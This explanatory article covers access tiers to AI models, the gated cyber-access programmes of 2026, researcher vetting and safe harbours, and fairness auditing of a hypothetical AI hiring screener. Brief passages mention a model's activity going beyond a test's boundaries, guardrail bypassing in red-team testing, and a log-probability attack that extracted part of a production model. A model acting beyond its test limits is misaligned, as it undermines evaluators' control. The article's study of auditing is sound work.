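# How access tiers for AI models affect outside scrutiny and challenges to AI-mediated decisions

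## Model access and the ability to challenge a decision

Companies that develop large AI models give different groups different levels of access to them. The developer's own engineers can examine any part of a model. Business customers can send it text, get text back and log the exchange. Researchers and regulators see what the company chooses to show them or the law requires it to show. Each of these levels is an access tier, defined by what a party can see of a model or do with it, and the conditions for getting that access.

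The tiers matter outside the industry because organisations now use such models to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment. Someone who thinks a decision was wrong has to find out how it was made, but companies they have never dealt with hold most of the relevant material. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, write that outsiders bear the results of these systems but "have little ability to scrutinize or contest" them. It is harder to say how much of this the access tiers cause and how much comes from other problems, such as missing records or weak rights of appeal.

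### One rejected application

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a job as a payroll clerk. The employer gets four hundred applications and screens them with a tool it rents from a software firm. The firm has no model of its own, so its tool extracts the text of each CV and sends it, with the job description and some instructions, to a large language model running on an AI company's servers. The model returns a score out of 100, and the recruiter sees a shortlist of everyone who scored 70 or more. The applicant scores 64, but nobody tells her this. She gets a two-line email saying that other candidates matched the role more closely.

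The AI company is the provider: it develops the model and controls access to it. The software firm is the vendor, the employer is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person. (The EU's AI Act uses the words differently. There the vendor counts as a provider too, a "downstream" one, because it puts the finished recruitment system on the market.)

Real systems look much like this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study by academics and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes a five-step process. Software parses the CV, converts it into a form that it can compare with the job description, scores it and draws up a shortlist, and then human resources staff decide. Several of these steps can use a third party's model. The vendor must show that the whole system complies with the law, but depends on the model's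 developer for much of the technical information this requires. If the vendor cannot get that information, neither can the employer or the applicant.

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) examines a recruitment tool in actual use. The tool translates every candidate's answers, which evens out some differences in grammar and spelling but also loses some information, so the software may not judge the words the candidate wrote. Its maker classed the tool as high-risk under the AI Act but stressed that it only supports recruiters and does not make hiring decisions by itself. The recruiter in the invented case also formally made the decision, but never opened the file of anyone who scored below 70.

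### What a party can see

The vendor's tool reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. A system prompt is a standing instruction sent with each request, such as to score the CV against the job description and ignore gaps in employment. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how it turns an input into an output. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing one input. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text. They could show whether the score of 64 was nearly certain or only slightly more probable than 71.

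The standard names for levels of access come from software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied them to AI and added some of their own in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an examiner sends inputs to a system and observes its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities, or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data). White-box access is full access to weights, activations and architecture. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. It does not rank above or below the others, since someone could read every document the provider has without ever querying the model.

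Writers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access in different places. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as needing white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access and the freedom to rewrite the training objective as white-box access. The difference matters little to the applicant.

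A second ambiguity matters much more. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, defines a grey-box investigator as one who has the logs, the system prompts, the document stores the model consulted and the record of its actions, but nothing from inside the model. This is typically a firm that uses someone else's model. A firm with complete logs but no log-probabilities has only black-box access by the first definition, while a researcher with log-probabilities but no logs has almost no meaningful access by the second. If an audit reports only "grey-box access", readers can't tell which kind the auditors had.

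Below, "grey-box access" has the first meaning and excludes logs, and "deployment records" means the logs, system prompts, retrieved documents, thresholds and settings in force when a decision was made. These records are probably more useful to the applicant than anything inside the model. An expert could use log-probabilities to study how the model tends to score payroll clerks, but the deployment records could show that the tool had dropped the second page of her CV.

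Some questions can be answered without deep access. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), published by the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that a researcher looking for unlawfully discriminatory outcomes may need only the inputs and outputs, but that judging what a malicious user could do with an advanced model may require far more.

### Who may see it, and on what terms

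Depth of access is what a party can see, while eligibility covers who may see it, for how long, and under what conditions. Two evaluators with identical black-box access can do very different work if one has a week and the other a month. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat time as a separate dimension, alongside access to the model and information about it. They report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

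Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. There are reasons for some conditions. An audit of loan recommendations might expose applicants' personal data, and NTIA concludes that companies need to vet researchers and limit what they can access. But researchers also face risks, including claims that they broke a company's terms of service.

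The idea of managing access in this way took shape around 2020 because AI developers worried that people would misuse their models. It had little to do with appeals. Shevlane (2022) named the approach and set out its theory in *Structured Access*. People can copy a model as information or use it as a tool, and a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can let people use it without letting them copy it. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. The developer could then control who used the model and for what purpose, and prevent users from modifying it to escape those controls. Shevlane answered the possible objection that this concentrates power in the developer's hands by arguing that governments could regulate access and require a minimum of it for outside researchers. Shevlane also argued that handing out software does not distribute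 power evenly, since an employee with a copy of a surveillance system still could not use it on the boss. This last point applies fairly well to the rejected applicant, because she could not learn the employer's cut-off from a copy of the model.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six steps: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a web page or similar interface, API access, downloadable, and fully open. At several of these steps, a developer can also choose whether to admit everyone or only selected users, as in the gated releases of 2026. More openness makes outside audits easier and misuse harder to control. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, added that a model can be available without being accessible. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took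 at least eight specialised processors, at a cost of about $200,000.

### Scrutiny, contestation and recourse

Scrutiny is outside examination of how a system behaves, usually across many cases. For example, a researcher might submit two thousand CVs to a screening tool and check whether scores vary with the candidate's name. Contestation is a claim that a decision, or the use of a system, is wrong and should be changed. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a model may perform similarly across demographic groups and still discriminate against one individual, and that a model that harms a group may not harm every member. The burden of proof also differs, because developers and decision-makers have to show that a model is reliable overall and have experts to do it, while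 a person contesting a decision has to find the error herself.

Still, scrutiny can support a challenge, especially a collective one. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI. The experts distinguished individual from collective challenges, and the courts from other channels such as mediation or an ombudsperson. They doubted that individual complaints do much to change a system. A collective challenge targets the pattern of decisions, which an audit can document.

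Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision next time. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write that recourse takes the present decision as correct, whereas contestation starts from the suspicion that it is not. Huang and Grote give an example in which both apply. Kenji, a rejected job candidate, would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. The first fact helps him plan, while the second gives him grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. An employer that can choose which fact to tell him has an obvious reason to choose the first.

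An explanation of a decision is different from evidence that can test the explanation. Suppose an employer tells a job applicant that she was rejected because she lacked experience with payroll software. This may be true, but to check it, someone would need either the text that the AI tool extracted from her CV, the system prompt, the score and the cut-off, or a way to run counterfactual tests. In these tests, they would resubmit her application with chosen details changed, such as two more years with the software or a different name, and see whether the result changes.

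Even an accurate explanation may not establish whether a decision was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This absurd result suggests that the model goes wrong somewhere near her case, but it does not show that she would have repaid the loan she asked for. Huang and Grote set a lower initial standard. They ask whether the information shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, and treat the evidence needed to overturn the decision as a further step.

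### Who sees what

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the access that different auditors of AI systems typically have. Internal teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have either white-box or grey-box access, and researchers and ordinary users have black-box access. The rejected applicant has less access than an ordinary user because she has never queried the screening tool and has only one result, from an input she did not see in full. The table below adds her to these groups and applies to the invented case. Cells marked "contract" vary with the agreements between the companies, and cells marked "law" vary with the jurisdiction.

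| Party | Model internals | Deployment records | Query access | Power to change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | All | Its own logs of requests and replies, while it keeps them (contract, law) | Unlimited for the model; none for the vendor's tool | None; can alter or withdraw the model |
| Vendor | None, or a few signals such as log-probabilities (contract) | System prompt, extracted CV text, scores, settings (contract, law) | Model and tool (contract) | None; can correct the tool and rerun the case |
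| Deployer | None | Shortlist and cut-off; scores and prompts if the vendor shares them (contract, law) | Tool only (contract) | Full |
| Regulator | None unless it has powers to demand them (law) | On demand, where it has the powers (law) | Public version of the model; tool on demand (law) | From none to a binding order (law) |
| Researcher | None, or some under a research programme (contract) | Usually none (contract, law) | Public version of the model; rarely the tool (contract) | None |
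| Affected person | None | Whatever the employer discloses or must disclose (law) | Public version of the model at most (contract) | None; can ask for a review (law) |

Under almost any contract, the provider can see everything inside the model but has no say in who gets the job. That decision belongs to the employer, which can reverse the rejection right away but can't see any of the model.

Contracts decide most of what information the provider, vendor and employer keep and share, including how long each keeps its logs, whether the employer may read the system prompt, and whether the API returns log-probabilities. The law can override some of these terms. Punzi and colleagues cite provisions of the AI Act on record-keeping, on the information that a deployer must receive about a high-risk system, and on the affected person's right to a meaningful explanation from the deployer. The EU's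 data protection regulation also gives people a right to human intervention and to contest a decision, but only where the decision is based solely on automated processing, and in this case the employer can argue that it was not because the recruiter was involved.

The regulator's row varies most. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example, an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator investigates afterwards with black-box access and needs the provider's cooperation for anything more. Vadlamani and colleagues give regulators grey-box or white-box access. Both can be right, since the first paper describes an investigator with no power to compel disclosure and the second describes an agency that can review a company's documentation and logs.

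## How providers decide who gets which access

Many of the cells marked "contract" in the table above depend on choices the provider makes first. The provider decides which features of a model to offer, how many requests to accept, what to charge, whom to admit and when to cut someone off. The vendor in the payroll case has ordinary commercial access, which almost any business can buy. Security firms can apply for tiers in which the model refuses fewer requests. Academics can apply for free credits, which mostly buy more use of the ordinary tier rather than deeper access to the model.

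### The controls that make up a tier

Every language model API returns text, and the provider decides what other access to offer. Without log-probabilities, an examiner would have to submit the payroll applicant's CV dozens of times to see how much the score of 64 varied. Fine-tuning would let her check how easily further training changes the model's behaviour. Visible reasoning, the working text that many models produce before an answer, might suggest that a career gap lowered the score, although this text may not reflect what actually produced the score. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

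Rate limits and prices limit how large a test an auditor can run. Suppose an auditor submits two thousand CVs under ten different names each, and each request uses about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 200 of output. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in spring 2026. At those prices, the test would cost about $1,500, before any charge for reasoning. It would take about seven hours at 50 requests a minute, but more than a year at 50 a day. Most research groups could afford the test, but they could not have run it because Anthropic didn't offer Mythos Preview to the public.

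Providers use identity checks and region to decide who can buy access at all. OpenAI lists common reasons why an organisation fails verification for its API, including an expired document, a selfie that does not match the ID, and failure to meet "current eligibility requirements". An organisation can easily replace an expired document, but it learns very little from the last reason. OpenAI also withholds its special tiers for cybersecurity work from some regions, regardless of applicants' credentials.

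A provider may grant access only to users who let it keep their data. Anthropic requires this of everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the model's safeguards for approved security work, so that it can watch for misuse. Under the April 2026 application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, organisations whose contracts bar the company from keeping their data were not eligible. Anthropic has since opened the program to some that hold an exemption for its strongest models. Retained logs might later help someone reconstruct a decision, but an auditor who tests with real CVs leaves other people's personal data with the company she is examining and lets it see what she is testing.

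In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that all but DeepSeek set extra requirements for high-stakes uses. Anthropic counts employment among these uses and requires a human in the loop and adequate disclosure to the people affected. OpenAI requires human review. If the vendor in the payroll case uses either company's model, it has agreed to terms that would help the job applicant. She normally could not enforce them because she is not a party to the contract, but she could complain to the provider if she knew which one it was.

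Providers can also end access. OpenAI can withdraw a person's cyber access if they switch off the required account security. Retiring a model ends access for every customer. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and after that no customer will be able to rerun old tests on the model through the API.

### The gated releases of 2026

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, alongside a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing software or planning to break into it. Filters that stop attackers also stop defenders, so OpenAI decided to judge the person as well as the request. Teams that wanted more permissive models than verification alone provided could ask to join an invite-only group.

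In April Anthropic went further and gave Mythos Preview only to "a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in a blog post by the vendor WaveSpeedAI, access was "invitation-only" with "no self-serve sign-up". The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that were not publicly named also received access. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more. Anthropic restricted later versions in a similar way. The list of announcements in its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to version 5.1 as limited to "a small set of vetted organizations".

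OpenAI presented its own approach as more open. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", one of its cyber researchers told reporters in April (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). But the company gave its more permissive model first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. In August it divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for proving that a flaw can be exploited (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). When OpenAI prepared its next model, Astra, for wide release, Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) that only a limited group of testers would get its full power.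 By then the main practical difference from Anthropic's approach was that people could apply to OpenAI for access.

In June, the US government also controlled access to some models, so an outside researcher could satisfy the provider and still have no access. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and how OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. At first, customers needed the government's approval to use GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's announcements, the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once the government had agreed.

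These tiers have little direct effect on hiring. OpenAI forbids members to resell their cyber access or build it into products for customers, so the payroll vendor could not lawfully use that access to run its tool. The June restriction was different because it covered a general-purpose model. While it lasted, a researcher without approval could not have run CVs through GPT-5.6 Sol, even if an approved company was using it to rank applicants.

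### How the companies vetted applicants

The help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic set out most of the requirements below.

| Programme | Who can get in | What they must provide | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue for individuals | Adults in supported regions with a paid plan | Proof of identity, stronger account security, a physical security key | Another attempt if the system offers one; Support cannot change the result |
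| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations with separate approval | Details of the organisation and its planned work; for the strongest cyber model, also a list of approved network addresses | Support cannot change the result |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Organisations; individuals for the "Defense" level only | Identity details, a description of the security work, a signed statement about security controls | Repeat attempts at the identity check, then a help form |
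| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Organisations that Anthropic invited | No application existed | Nothing to appeal |

OpenAI's identity requirements are fairly precise and even exclude two specific models of security key. Its other criteria are much looser. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security firm can cite its customers as evidence of that ability, but it is harder to see what a doctoral student would cite. OpenAI also states that a purchase or contract cannot guarantee access to the specialised model.

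The requirements also changed while people were using the programme. In July, Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that individual members without a physical key would return to ordinary access on 1 September. OpenAI's help page later gave the date as 1 October. A key costs little, and the rule makes it harder for a thief to take over an account that can produce working attacks, but it is another requirement that can interrupt a long study.

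### Refusals and revocations

OpenAI gives rejected applicants very little explanation or recourse. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision or reveal the checks behind it. In a thread on the company's developer forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant described passing an identity check by an outside firm, Persona, and then getting a message that the account was ineligible or the identity could not be verified. The message suggested contacting support, but by the applicant's account, support replied that it could not escalate the case or find out what was wrong. The same person had passed Anthropic's verification immediately.

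Like the researcher, the payroll applicant received a result without the reasons behind it, from an organisation whose front-line staff may not know them. The researcher has much less at stake, however, because they keep an ordinary account and can use a competitor's model.

Anthropic offers somewhat more recourse. People can repeat a failed identity check several times and then ask staff to review it, and anyone whose account the company has banned can appeal. These routes do not obviously help a researcher who proved her identity but whose work Anthropic judged unsuitable.

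In August 2026, TechCrunch reported that researchers had lost access to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. According to *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a summary by the market-analysis site SentiSense, five of them spoke to TechCrunch. OpenAI blamed a technical error, told one researcher "this was an issue on our end", and asked those affected to verify their identity again. SentiSense found no evidence that the revocations were part of a crackdown, although OpenAI had paused some model training over security concerns the same week. There is also no sign that OpenAI removed these researchers because of something they had found.

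The remedy is more troubling than the error because OpenAI does not promise to restore the access it wrongly removed. On a help page apparently about the same event, OpenAI apologises for removing Daybreak Blue accounts through a fault in its verification process and invites their owners to reapply, but it judges them under its current requirements. Someone who qualified in the spring could therefore lose access through OpenAI's mistake in August and not get it back because the requirements had since tightened.

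### Reasons for restriction

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to restrict access to models that can hack. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about. Attackers could use the same tool that helps defenders find these flaws. Giving evaluators access carries risks too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the boundaries of a test. Some such tests lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Providers have good reason to check that evaluators who need that kind of access have a secure place to use it.

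Vetting reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". According to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Cyber Restrictions 2026*, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos despite Anthropic's restrictions. Restrictions that a few people get past may still keep out thousands, but a provider can't treat a short list of approved users as proof of safety.

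Providers also worry about copying. In distillation, a competitor sends a model large numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post dated 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Extra features can make copying easier. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using log-probabilities and a setting that let users raise or lower the chance of particular tokens. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Such changes may also deprive honest examiners of the same information.

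Theft of the weights is worse because a company cannot recall a stolen copy. That risk is a reason not to send weights to auditors, but a much weaker reason to stop them from studying a model on the provider's own machines. A later section examines this arrangement.

User privacy and scarce computing power also justify some limits. A provider's logs hold the CVs, medical questions and private messages of people who never agreed to take part in research, and researchers' requests use processors that could serve paying customers. But privacy is a poor reason to deny people their own records, and the CV test above would cost only about as much as a laptop. A provider could reasonably ration more expensive experiments, such as those that fine-tune the largest models or examine their internals.

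These arguments support tight control over dangerous capabilities, weights and other people's data, but they give hardly any reason to withhold the text that the screening tool extracted from the payroll applicant's CV, or her score of 64. The case for withholding the system prompt and the cut-off is less clear, because later candidates might tailor their CVs to them. However, that is a concern for the employer and the vendor, unrelated to the safety of the model.

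### Terms of service for researchers

Most academics who study these models open an account and accept the same terms as everyone else, so they may test only what those terms allow.

Davidson and colleagues collected the five companies' terms in November 2025. They listed each clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed, then checked the other companies' documents against that list, adding categories as they went. Google's rules were hard to assemble because they were spread across general policies rather than collected in one set for its Gemini models. The final list has 15 categories of restriction. Anthropic's terms cover all of them and OpenAI's cover 13. Only four categories appear in all five companies' terms: illegal activity, violence and hatred, child safety, and platform abuse.

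Rules against platform abuse can hinder outside scrutiny because they often cover bypassing a model's guardrails, as well as evading a ban. To find out whether a hiring model will rank candidates by religion when asked indirectly, a tester has to try to bypass its guardrails, and the logs of that test can look identical to those of abuse.

Some prohibitions also cover research on decisions about people. OpenAI's terms rule out using its services to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". This rule makes sense for police forces, but read literally, it could also stop a criminologist from asking the model for such predictions to show that they are biased. Davidson and colleagues call cases like this gray areas, in which researchers have to guess how the company would interpret its rule. Companies also revise their terms at irregular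 intervals, so a study may stop complying partway through.

Comparing documents can show what a company reserves the right to do, but not how often it suspends researchers. If enforcement is rare, vague wording may matter little in practice. But it could still matter a lot, because a cautious university ethics board will read the wording and not the enforcement record.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) classified the kinds of access a provider might give, looked at how often published safety research used each kind, and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They found that insufficient access often limited research, but that the access required varied greatly between research areas. They therefore recommended research APIs that would offer more access than commercial APIs do.

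In the payroll case, the variation in access matters more than the general shortage. A researcher with an ordinary account can run many tests of bias, provided they can use the tool itself or reproduce its prompt. Explaining why the model penalises certain names might require access to its activations, which researcher credits do not provide.

### Twelve African evaluation projects

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied what researchers can do when others own most of the resources they use. They searched for projects from November 2022 to December 2025 that evaluated AI systems in connection with African languages, institutions or users. From more than 200 candidates, they examined 47 closely and kept 12. Ten of these tested models or benchmarks, and the other two criticised an existing benchmark or reviewed published studies without running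 tests. Three researchers coded every project separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

They described each project along four dimensions. Power covers who designs the test and who controls the computers, data, money and model access it needs. Access covers the terms on which outsiders may use those resources, such as for how long. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to describe. Independence is whether the evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and continue their work without someone else's approval.

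The people who knew the language or the patients often did not run the models. In a joint exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes, Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, while Kenya annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the next exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore also ran. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a fetal ultrasound study, but researchers in Barcelona did all the computing. The researchers used a single ordinary graphics card, so the work wasn't divided this way because it needed expensive hardware.

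Other teams ran their own tests with varying degrees of control. Sunbird AI in Uganda used processors paid for with a foundation grant. The South African SAfriSenti project used university machines and bought some cloud services. Masakhane, an African research community, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on its Uhura benchmark through the companies' public APIs. It used free credits from OpenAI and saw only the models' inputs and outputs. None of the 12 projects documents access to a proprietary model's internals, or to any model before release.

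Poverty is only part of the explanation. Adan and colleagues also coded each member institute's role in three joint exercises and found that only Kenya's and Canada's had no documented runs in any of them. The published reports can't show whether either institute preferred its role. The consequences were clearer in the exercise with Kenya's fraud tasks, where automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and disagreed most for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but other institutes controlled the scoring tools.

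No programme offered long-term access that renewed automatically. OpenAI's researcher programme did not disclose how long access lasted, and researchers had to submit a new application to renew it, which the company could refuse. Anthropic also required researchers to reapply, and Amazon's credits ran in 12-month cycles. One benchmark, IrokoBench, had to combine support from five short-term sources. Short-term access may be enough for a single paper, but it is poorly suited to monitoring a hiring model over several years, because the provider may replace the model several times and each replacement may treat candidates differently.

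### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for specified conduct. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two kinds for AI research, including red teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under the technical one, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for such work.

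The technical promise is harder to design, because the company has to tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, so that the provider would not choose its own critics. They also asked for a fair and transparent way to appeal suspensions. Several companies had already made a legal promise to people who report security flaws. Such a promise does little for someone who shows that a model gives women lower scores, because that is not a security flaw in the usual sense.

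The programmes of 2026 put part of this into practice, mainly for security work. Verified researchers can now send OpenAI's or Anthropic's models requests that would otherwise be refused. But the provider still does the vetting, and researchers cannot appeal OpenAI's verification decisions to Support. Even after approval, some requests may be refused or sent to a fallback model instead of the one the researcher chose.

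OpenAI also restricts members to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. The rule is easy to defend because computer crime laws often require much the same, but it lets the owner of a system veto its examination. If a researcher suspects that a recruitment platform leaks candidates' files, she cannot use Daybreak to probe it unless the platform agrees. Neither company's cyber programme gives comparable protection to someone studying discrimination, who would have to rely on the general terms and hope that the provider interprets them generously.

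### Does dependence bias the findings?

Critics often argue that researchers who rely on a provider for access will go easy on it. Adan and colleagues draw on Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), which describes the pressure on researchers who depend on industry resources, even when nobody censors them. The argument is plausible because a team that needs new credits next year has a reason not to embarrass the company that grants them.

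Their own results seem to fit, since they rated independence as high only for Sunbird and SAfriSenti, the two projects where the team controlled both the design and the resources. No project where the team controlled only the design was rated above "partial". They acknowledge that this follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. They also treat a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control but a company's credits as only partly so. Lelapa AI in South Africa got a lower rating than Sunbird because Microsoft could withdraw its cloud credits, even though Lelapa was mainly building and testing its own small model and Microsoft had no obvious stake in the result.

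Some restrictions are documented and can be shown without assuming that companies pressure researchers. Companies prohibit attempts to breach guardrails and decide when credits end. They can also remove an account by mistake and decline to promise its return. Brundage and colleagues noted that developers also have influence over evaluations done under contract. None of the commercial research programmes that the African projects used discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. Uhura tested OpenAI's models, and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI, which is a conflict of interest whether or not it affected the work.

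There is much less evidence that a provider's support has changed a result. Adan and colleagues describe no case where a company altered or blocked a finding, but they worked from public documents, and a study dropped for fear of losing access would leave none. A better test would compare evaluations of the same model by teams with and without the provider's support, ideally with methods registered in advance so that abandoned studies stayed visible. Until someone does this, it is fair to conclude that dependence on providers limits which questions researchers can study and for how long. It is reasonable to suspect that it also makes their findings less critical, but this has not been shown.

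Giving up the provider's help also has a disadvantage. One of the 12 projects, led from Kenya, criticised OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on Western clinical assumptions. The researchers used only public documents, so OpenAI had no access to withdraw. They proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines but did not run it on any model.

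## What an audit can find at each level of access

The number of CVs a researcher can send largely determines what she can learn from testing the payroll vendor's tool for discrimination. Deeper access matters more for other questions, such as whether an auditor gets the same answers as a paying customer.

### A fairness test by queries alone

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who make the shortlist, which in the payroll case means scoring 70 or more. The selection-rate gap, or demographic parity gap, is the difference between two groups' rates. If the tool shortlists 50% of the men and 40% of the women, the gap is 10 percentage points. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is a warning sign. The women's rate here is exactly 80% of the men's, so it is at the threshold.

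With a limited number of CVs, luck can produce a gap that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. If the tester uses separate CVs for the two groups, the number she needs in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. For rates of 50% and 40%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 CVs per group. Telling 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. The larger test needs 3,120 requests, which would cost about $230 at the Mythos Preview prices used earlier.

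An auditor can learn little from a test with 25 CVs per group. Suppose 13 of the 25 men's CVs pass and 10 of the 25 women's. The gap is 12 points, but the margin of error is about plus or minus 27 points, so the tool could be doing anything from favouring men by 39 points to favouring women by 15. An auditor could truthfully report "no significant difference" for a tool that discriminates heavily. With 385 CVs per group, the margin shrinks to about 7 points.

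The tester can often use fewer CVs by sending matched pairs, which are two copies of the same CV with different names. Differences in experience and education then cancel out, and only the pairs in which one version passes and the other fails contribute to the measured gap. Suppose that only the man's version passes in 15% of pairs and only the woman's in 5%. The gap is still 10 points, but she can detect it with the same reliability using about 155 pairs, or 310 requests instead of 770. She needs just as many requests as before if the scores are so erratic that the two versions pass or fail independently of each other.

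Matched pairs, though, show only whether the name affects the score. A tool that ignored names but marked down CVs with career gaps would pass this test and might still reject more women than men. To find that out, the tester needs CVs that differ in the ways real men's and women's CVs do, which requires the larger sample.

Auditors cannot settle which gap between groups matters by running more queries. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in false positives, the people whom the tool wrongly classed as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning a given score indicated the same risk for each group. Both measures depend on what people later did. An employer never finds out how well rejected candidates would have done the job,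 so neither measure is easy to apply to hiring.

### The argument for deeper access

Google told the EU in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and argue for the opposite view. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

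1. An AI system accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so testers pick the ones they think relevant and can miss rare failures.
2. Testers who see only the final output cannot study the parts of a system separately, for example to tell what the model does from what a filter does.
3. The results depend on the inputs the testers choose, and a developer who knows the test can change the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.
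4. Explanations built from inputs and outputs often get the causes of a decision wrong, and a language model's own account of its reasons tends not to match how it reached its answer.
5. Finding a failure in this way gives little guidance on how to repair it.
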